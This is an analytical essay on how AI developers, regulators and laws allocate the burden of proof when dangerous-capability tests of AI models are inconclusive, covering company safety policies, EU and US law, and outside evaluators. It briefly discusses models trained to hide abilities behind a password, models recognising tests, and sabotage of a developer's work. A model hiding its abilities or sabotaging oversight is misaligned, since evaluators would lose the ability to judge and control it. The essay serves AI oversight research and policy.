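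The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models a limited way to contest an evaluation. Article 94 extends to them the procedural rights in EU market surveillance law, which normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure against them. The Act does not add a right to a second evaluation by an expert of the developer's choice, so a developer would lack the express right to a second opinion that Steffensen had under a directive. But the court's questions about a fair hearing would also be relevant to a case that depended on one technical evaluation. A developer would have a real opportunity to answer the evidence if it had received the transcripts, but probably not if it had received only a score.

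## Where doubt falls in AI developers' rules and in AI law

AI developers write most of the limits on their models' dangerous abilities, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Their policies set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that they could not show were below one of these thresholds.

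### Thresholds described in words

A breath-alcohol limit is a number, and the instrument reports in the same unit. A dangerous-capability threshold is usually a description. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the voluntary policy of the company that makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its test reports:

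- CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of a known kind.
- CB-2 covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The weapons in question could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

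Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting people try to build a weapon. Developers instead have experts and non-experts try to get useful help from the model, and they use automated tests to score it on related scientific tasks. For CB-2, Anthropic has models design RNA sequences and predict which altered versions of a virus shell will still package genetic material.

The tester is uncertain both about the score, which varies from run to run, and about what that score implies about somebody with a real laboratory and bad intentions. Repeated runs give a standard uncertainty for the score but do not measure the second uncertainty, so a developer cannot calculate an allowance as a forensic laboratory does.

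### Anthropic's numerical buffer

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. Tripling both, for example, increases effective compute ninefold. Anthropic meant the buffer to keep a model from growing past a threshold before the next round of tests, so it covered future progress more than measurement error.

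The buffer rule lasted a year. In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It also reported that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was small, but if a test understates a model's abilities, the real buffer is smaller than the measured one.

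Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, allowed a model to have the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This was a proof-of-compliance rule that didn't state the size of its allowance. In the earlier example with a limit of 100, "sufficiently far" could mean 91.8 or 84.5, depending on the standard of proof.

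### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. All its earlier models had run under a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-3, but applied it anyway. In the announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the company called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been possible for every earlier model.

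On the same day, Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level up, ASL-4, and that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, needed ASL-3. It had the burden of proof in both decisions, as it did in deciding whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It could not rule out that need, so it applied the stronger safeguards. If the rule had required proof that the model had crossed the threshold, the same evidence would have left Opus 4 under ASL-2.

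Anthropic still released Opus 4 after the decision. ASL-3 added software that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks a narrow class of weapons information. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic could remove or relax these measures if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

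Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started building the safeguards earlier, when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. A developer that has to design safeguards after a doubtful result must delay its release, which gives it a strong reason to interpret the result favourably.

Harlan's comparison of the two errors helps explain why Anthropic could be cautious. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do one fiftieth of the harm of releasing a dangerous model without them. The developer should then add them if the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the only precaution available were to withhold the model, and doing so needlessly did a tenth of the harm, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 11, or about 9%. The harms are invented, but the difference shows why a company can more easily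 say "we treat this model as over the threshold" than "we will not release it".

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February 2026. The company had expected its thresholds to be clear signals that the whole industry could agree on, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", another name for the doubtful zone. Models scored too high on the tests for Anthropic to argue easily that they were safe, but the scores did not prove that they were dangerous.

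The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. For each threshold, it recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because the world might be less safe if a careful company stopped while others continued.

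Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument for safety and delay as needed until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety and its own safeguards are weaker. Both promises depend on evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether these conditions apply. It is therefore free to continue when it is unsure about competitors, although it says it may also pause in other circumstances.

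Anthropic's policy has no general clause on inconclusive tests, and it allocates doubt differently from one threshold to the next. One threshold is met once it is "plausible" that a model could sabotage its developer's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This threshold is precautionary, because the developer has to make its case for safety before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

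The threshold for automated research works the other way and is closer to a proof-of-breach rule. Anthropic will consider it met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has at least doubled for reasons that likely relate to automation. In the second case, automation need only be a plausible explanation for the doubling, but the doubling itself must be observed or expected, and inconclusive evidence of it leaves the model below the threshold.

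Anthropic had found it hard to apply the opposite rule here. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out" a crossing was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. In response, it again took on a duty without conceding that the threshold had been reached, publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk similar to what the policy would have required after a crossing.

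### CB-1 and CB-2 in September 2026

The difference between a company's finding and its precautions is clearest for biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly in the tests from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying" for CB-2 in that earlier model. A model that lacks an ability that the scarce specialists have cannot replace them, however well it does on other tasks.

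A persistent weakness is better evidence than the absence of alarming results. But the comparison also carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement, which was not firm. Three weeks before, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic (2026) had called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If developers compare each new model only with the last, modest differences can also add up to a large one, so they need to check against the threshold itself from time to time.

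MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision and found that the decision rested mostly on exercises with human testers, in which models failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. It identified no automated CB-2 test newer than the RNA design task, which Anthropic introduced in May. Human exercises may be the best evidence available for an ability like judgement, but they are hard to repeat in large numbers, and experts may disagree about whether a piece of advice was good enough.

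Anthropic has also changed what counts as crossing a threshold. In 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Since a revision in May 2026, a model meets the CB-2 threshold only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. A model can provide considerable help without replacing a specialist, which is how Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers and still be below the threshold. Anthropic said it made the revision to track the threat more closely. Moving a limit can change a result as much as changing who gets the benefit of the doubt.

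Anthropic's decision on CB-2 is closest to a face-value rule, since the company acts on its best judgement even though some doubt remains. A strict proof-of-compliance rule would require Anthropic to state how confident it must be, and outsiders cannot tell whether "some uncertainty" means a 5% or a 30% chance of being wrong. However, some of this doubt did affect the safeguards, even though it did not change the label. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Under its policy, it plans similar protections for models that do reach CB-2, at least as strong as ASL-3 and covering a wider range of uses.

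Some of that burden falls on users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use the more permissive version. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity. In that area, the company chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1, knowing that its filters would block some harmless requests. The margin is an allowance in the ordinary sense, but it applies to each request rather than to the decision about the model.

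Uncertainty about a test can also help the developer. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the targets of the manipulation were simulated and because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for it to distinguish them. Both are real faults, but a score near the top is not evidence that the model is below the tier. Under a proof-of-compliance rule, the developer would have to find a better test or act as though the model had reached the tier.

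Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators that tested that model before release, Frontier Design and METR. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, only when they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risk anyway. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

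### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two main thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI tests its own models and uses outside testers. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for more research if it cannot reach a conclusion. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

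In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks, as High for biological risk. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the test for High, and described the rating as a precaution. It did the same for cyber risk when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Both ratings follow the logic of the Opus 4 decision, in which the company releases a model that may be over the threshold with the safeguards for one that is.

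GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the doubt concerned the higher threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical cyber capability, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter controls. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of approved users have fuller access. Finding that Astra was over its highest threshold led OpenAI to restrict who could use the dangerous ability, but not to keep the model off the market.

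These decisions apply a proof-of-compliance rule, at least for adding safeguards. They do not show how strong the evidence must be for OpenAI to conclude that a model is below High. A company may say in a few prominent cases that it cannot rule out a danger and still have accepted weak evidence of safety in others.

Doubt can arise because a company may test one system and release another. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treats its test results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more parallel computation. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter to the risk or the safeguards. This saves work, but OpenAI must decide which tests to repeat by predicting how much stronger Pro is.

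### Warning lines and fixed cut-offs

Google DeepMind comes closer to setting a decision limit below the real one. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Early-warning tests have an alert threshold below each level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels. Google did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level, but planned more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

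A score above the alert line leads to more testing, as the action level does for workplace chemicals. This would be a proof-of-compliance rule if such a score kept a model off the market. The gap also has to cover both errors in today's test and progress before the next one. A gap large enough for six months of progress may be too small if the test also underestimates the model. Google's own staff run most of the tests, and internal safety and compliance councils review the response.

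xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has used a fixed number. Its risk policy of August 2025 allows release if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, for example about making weapons. This measures whether the safeguards work, not how capable the underlying model is, and it is a face-value rule, since the policy adds no allowance for error. With 100 test requests, a system that truly answers 7% of them would have about a 16% chance of passing. More requests would reduce that chance, but only if they resembled the ones that determined attackers would send.

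Meta's framework of February 2025 classes a model as high risk if it significantly helps someone towards a catastrophic outcome, and Meta commits not to release such a model until safeguards reduce the risk. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, crossing a comparable line mainly changes the safeguards.

The table classifies the main decisions by how the developer treats doubt.

| Developer and threshold | What doubt leads to | Closest rule | Stated numerical allowance | Effect on release |
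|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of 2024–25 | Stronger safeguards | Proof of compliance | None | Released with ASL-3 (Opus 4) |
| Anthropic, CB-2 in 2026 | Best judgement, plus expanded safeguards | Face value | None | Released |
| Anthropic, automated research in 2026 | Threshold not met | Mostly proof of breach | None | Released |
| OpenAI, High | Treated as High | Proof of compliance | None | Released with safeguards |
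| Google DeepMind, alert threshold | More testing and preparation | Proof of compliance for the alert, not for release | A gap below the critical level | Released |
| xAI, restricted requests | Score compared with 1 in 20 | Face value | None | Allowed below the cut-off |

### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

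Signatories define risk tiers, normally by measurable abilities, and decide in advance which risks they will accept. When they apply these criteria to a model, they must include a safety margin. It has to reflect three kinds of uncertainty:

- the model's abilities may improve after the assessment;
- the tests may have understated them, for example through poor elicitation, or similar tests may have been wrong before;
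- users may get around the safeguards, or the safeguards may fail.

The second item covers faults that all the tests share. The third matters to the decisions above because treating a model as over a threshold protects people only if the added safeguards work. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of defeating the safeguards, for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of 1%, and real attackers adapt, unlike a random sample of attempts.

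A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after including the margin. This is a proof-of-compliance rule, with the burden on the developer. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin or a confidence level, so each developer chooses its own margin and has to justify it. Two companies with the same test results could reach opposite decisions and both follow the Code.

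Developers send their assessments to the EU's AI Office, which can question them. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 and can order its own evaluation. But to fine a developer, it has to establish that the developer broke the rules. EU pesticide law divides the burden of proof similarly.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how large a margin a threshold needs or what a developer should do after an inconclusive test.

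The state therefore enforces whatever rule the developer has published for handling uncertain results. A company that promises to treat every unresolved result as crossing the threshold can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. A breach is harder to prove if the company promised only to use its judgement. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that reports a model as below a threshold on mixed evidence can usually rely on that exemption, and the state has to prove its case.

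Anthropic keeps its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers SB 53 and the EU Code. A change to its voluntary policy, like the one in February 2026, therefore doesn't by itself change what it has promised regulators.

New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set the limit in law instead of company policy, though the attorney general would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's approach more closely. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reporting. Like SB 53, it lets developers decide how to treat an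 inconclusive result.

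## Who holds the evidence about an AI model

When tests of an AI model are inconclusive, the developer can usually get better evidence more cheaply than a regulator can, because it has the computers, the model and the staff who built it. This is the standard argument for making developers prove that their models are below a dangerous-capability threshold. Its assumptions about evidence fit tax returns better than AI models.

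### The party with the cheaper evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof as a way to keep lawsuits cheap. In their model, the party with the burden presents the evidence only if it supports that party's case, and the opponent presents nothing. Applied to an AI threshold, their formula gives the burden to the authority if

p × C_A < (1 − p) × C_D

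where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, C_A is the authority's cost of showing that it is, and C_D is the developer's cost of showing that it is not.

If proof would cost the authority $20 million and the developer $5 million, the developer should have the burden when p, the probability that the model is above the threshold, is more than 20%. If poor access raises the authority's cost to $100 million, the developer should have it when p is more than about 5%. A developer's lower costs therefore don't justify giving it the burden regardless of p. If nearly all models are far below the threshold, making every developer prove it wastes money. The formula also counts only the cost of evidence, not the harm from a wrong decision.

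American courts often put the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. A taxpayer who disputes a bill in tax court has to prove his case because he has the financial records. If goods are damaged in storage, courts presume that the warehouse was careless, since the owner wasn't there to see what happened.

An older legal doctrine puts the burden of proving a fact on the party who has peculiar knowledge of it. In the English case *R v Turner* (1816), a carrier had pheasants and hares that only qualified people could lawfully possess. The law recognised about ten qualifications, and the court held that he had to prove he had one, so the prosecutor did not have to disprove them all. The doctrine has limits, since courts don't make a murder suspect disprove intent even though he knows best what he intended.

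In these cases the party with the burden of proof could often settle the matter with a document, such as a licence or a receipt. A developer has no such document to show that its model cannot help build a weapon.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Hay and Spier assume that both sides know what the evidence shows. A court can then infer a lot from silence, because a party with good evidence would have produced it. But a developer doesn't know everything its model can do, and has to create the evidence by testing. A missing result may mean that the test went badly or that nobody ran it. Putting the burden on the developer at least gives it a reason to run the test.

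They also assume that the court sees all of the evidence or none of it, reasoning that if one side presents only the favourable part, the other will supply the rest. This assumption fails badly for AI because an outsider usually doesn't have the rest. A developer with the burden of proof could meet it with a selection of good results, so the burden is much less useful without a right to inspect what the developer left out.

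Finally, the model assumes that producing the evidence costs little compared with what is at stake. That is plausible for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but less so for a small one.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, disputes the focus on which party can produce evidence more cheaply. He finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other party has the greatest effect on incentives. One possible reason is that a careful party who must prove its care has to pay for the proof, which makes care less rewarding. So putting the burden on developers may not make them more careful. But putting it on an authority can't create much of an incentive if the authority can't get the evidence.

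### How a capability can look smaller than it is

A developer controls five things that affect what a test finds. None of them requires bad faith to produce a misleadingly low result.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can train it further. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability. An outsider who can only send prompts may never find the hidden ability.

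**Versions without safeguards.** Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but the public version refuses four requests in five. A tester who counts refusals as failures will measure a success rate of 12%. The refusals may protect the public, but the 12% doesn't measure what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards.

**Elicitation effort.** If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88%. Outside testers often have little time. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through a programming interface for ten business days before its release (METR, 2026).

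A developer can choose tasks that its model happens to do badly, test an early version and release a later one, or keep its strongest models internal. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal Anthropic models raised one estimate of the speedup in AI progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

If a model crosses the danger line on three of ten tests and the developer publishes only the other seven results, readers see no failures.

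In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than query access, the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers. They say auditors need access to the model's inner workings to attack it more effectively and to retrain it. They add that documents, training data and internal test results help auditors decide where to look.

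*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for a useful audit. Auditors can repeat queries easily, use them on any kind of model and observe the actual system instead of a description of it. The two positions are compatible, because one successful query proves that a system can do something, while many failures may only show that the auditor asked badly. Query access is therefore much better for proving that a model is over a threshold than for confirming a developer's claim that it is below one.

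### Safety cases and affirmative safety

Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases, structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases*. They distinguish four arguments a developer could make:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
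- controls would stop it from doing so;
- it can be trusted not to, even though it could;
- AI advisers that are themselves credible judge it to be safe.

In the same year, Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed a legal duty of "affirmative safety". This proof-of-compliance rule would require a developer of high-risk AI to show that its activities kept risks below thresholds set by a regulator, whereas most current company policies let the developer choose the limits. The evidence would include the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and emergency plans.

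Another 2024 proposal, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, works through the argument that a model cannot cause serious harm by hacking. The developer starts with ways an attacker might use the model, derives test tasks from them, specifies how testers should run the tasks, and connects the results to the main claim. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by showing that an attacker would have better tools than the testers used.

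Developers have since begun to write arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

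Breaking an argument into claims helps outsiders say exactly where they disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Breaking an argument into claims doesn't make it strong, though. If a conclusion needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

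### Objections to putting the burden on developers

Nobody can test every prompt, tool and combination of models, so critics object that a developer can never prove a capability is absent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested. This difficulty also affects the cost formula. If showing absence costs the developer $50 million and showing presence costs the authority $20 million, the authority bears the burden under the formula unless p is above 71%.

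This objection defeats a demand for absolute proof, but not a burden of proof with a realistic standard, because proof in law and regulation has never meant certainty. The FDA asked diabetes drug companies to rule out a stated increase in risk, not to prove that their drugs were harmless. An AI developer could similarly have to show that skilled testers with a specified budget and set of tools failed at specified tasks. Others could check that claim, though it would be weaker evidence about attackers with more money or better tools. If too much doubt remained, the developer could base its case on its safeguards instead.

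Large firms can afford extensive testing more easily than small ones, and may even welcome a rule that keeps competitors out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which few start-ups could match. A regulator can limit the problem by exempting models that are clearly weaker than ones already tested, and by paying for shared tests. But a small company with a model near the threshold could do as much harm as a large one, so its size justifies subsidising the tests but not skipping them.

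**Secret information.** Only governments know some of the facts needed to judge a threat, such as classified details of nuclear weapons. It would be unfair to make a developer disprove a danger that the authorities won't describe. One solution is to divide the burden of proof by issue, as courts do. The government would have to define the danger or run the classified test itself, and the developer would provide the model and prove whatever it can test. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has already tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. However, neither the developer nor the public can properly check a secret result.

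A developer that must prove its model is safe also runs the tests, so it can design the model to pass them, as Volkswagen did with its cars. Drug companies have the same conflict of interest, but the FDA can examine data on individual patients and inspect trial sites. This is a valid objection to self-testing without inspection, but it doesn't support moving the burden of proof to the government, since an authority that relied on the developer's results to prove a breach would have the same problem.

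### Testing by government institutes

A government can reduce its dependence on developers by testing models itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. It said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and several private testers.

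Hay and Spier's analysis suggests why it is expensive for an authority to investigate for itself. The authority pays for an investigation in every case, whereas a party with the burden of proof produces evidence only when it helps that party. The extra cost is easier to justify for AI, because a developer can present evidence selectively and a government institute can use secret threat information. But in 2025 neither institute had a legal power to demand a model, so developers decided what to hand over and when.

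### What Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices and can examine training records, internal tests and decisions as well as the finished model.

More than 100 researchers and others soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the access a company gives its own senior risk assessors, editorial control, several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, and protection from retaliation. They also said evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the developer. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. The two companies already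 have a joint business group, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. It began with METR on 15 October. OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares some of the terms.

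| Evaluator | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
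| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees only | Own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

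The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI's other two assessors are METR, which will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

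OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

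Conversations with staff matter because an evaluator can't request a document it has never heard of. Under its terms, Apollo may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff think speaking to them is risky.

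### Evidence that the public still cannot see

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. They could criticise the company's reasoning but could not independently examine the underlying records. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither.

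METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence, including staff interviews and results from unreleased models. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders who could only query public models would not have had the same evidence for this estimate. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research.

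Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger. That is a serious reason to withhold them from the public, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic alone. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable result, but METR can't stop a release.

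The assessment began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can redact only material in categories fixed in advance, so the programme's reports will be a better test of those terms than the assessment is.

### Audits required by law

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see, whereas the AI companies do both. An evaluator that needs their permission for its next assessment has a reason not to offend them.

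A mandatory audit could remove that dependence if a regulator chose the auditor, set the scope and received the unredacted report. The White House accord of September 2026 contains only a voluntary commitment by companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. California's legislature voted in 2024 to require yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed the bill.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for developers to use independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already found safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint experts to evaluate it. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access without first having to prove what the model can do.

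## The same AI test results under each rule

Most dangerous-capability thresholds are described in words, so nobody can compare a test score with them directly. Suppose instead that a regulator allowed a model to succeed at no more than 20% of a large class of dangerous tasks. No regulator has set such a limit, but this hypothetical one shows how much the choice of rule can change the result.

### A hypothetical limit of 20% success

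The developer draws 100 independent tasks from the class, and the model attempts each one once. If the model's true success rate is exactly 20%, the chance of c or fewer successes is

P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c.

This gives a 4.7% chance of 13 or fewer successes and an 8.0% chance of 14 or fewer. If the regulator accepts a one-sided error of 5%, 13 is the highest score that proves compliance. The chance of 28 or more successes is 3.4% and the chance of 27 or more is 5.6%, so proving a breach takes a score of at least 28. Scores from 14 to 27 fall in the doubtful zone. A model that scores 17 fails only under the proof-of-compliance rule, and one that scores 23 passes only under the proof-of-breach rule.

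| Tasks | Proves compliance | Doubtful | Proves breach | True rate needed to prove compliance four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
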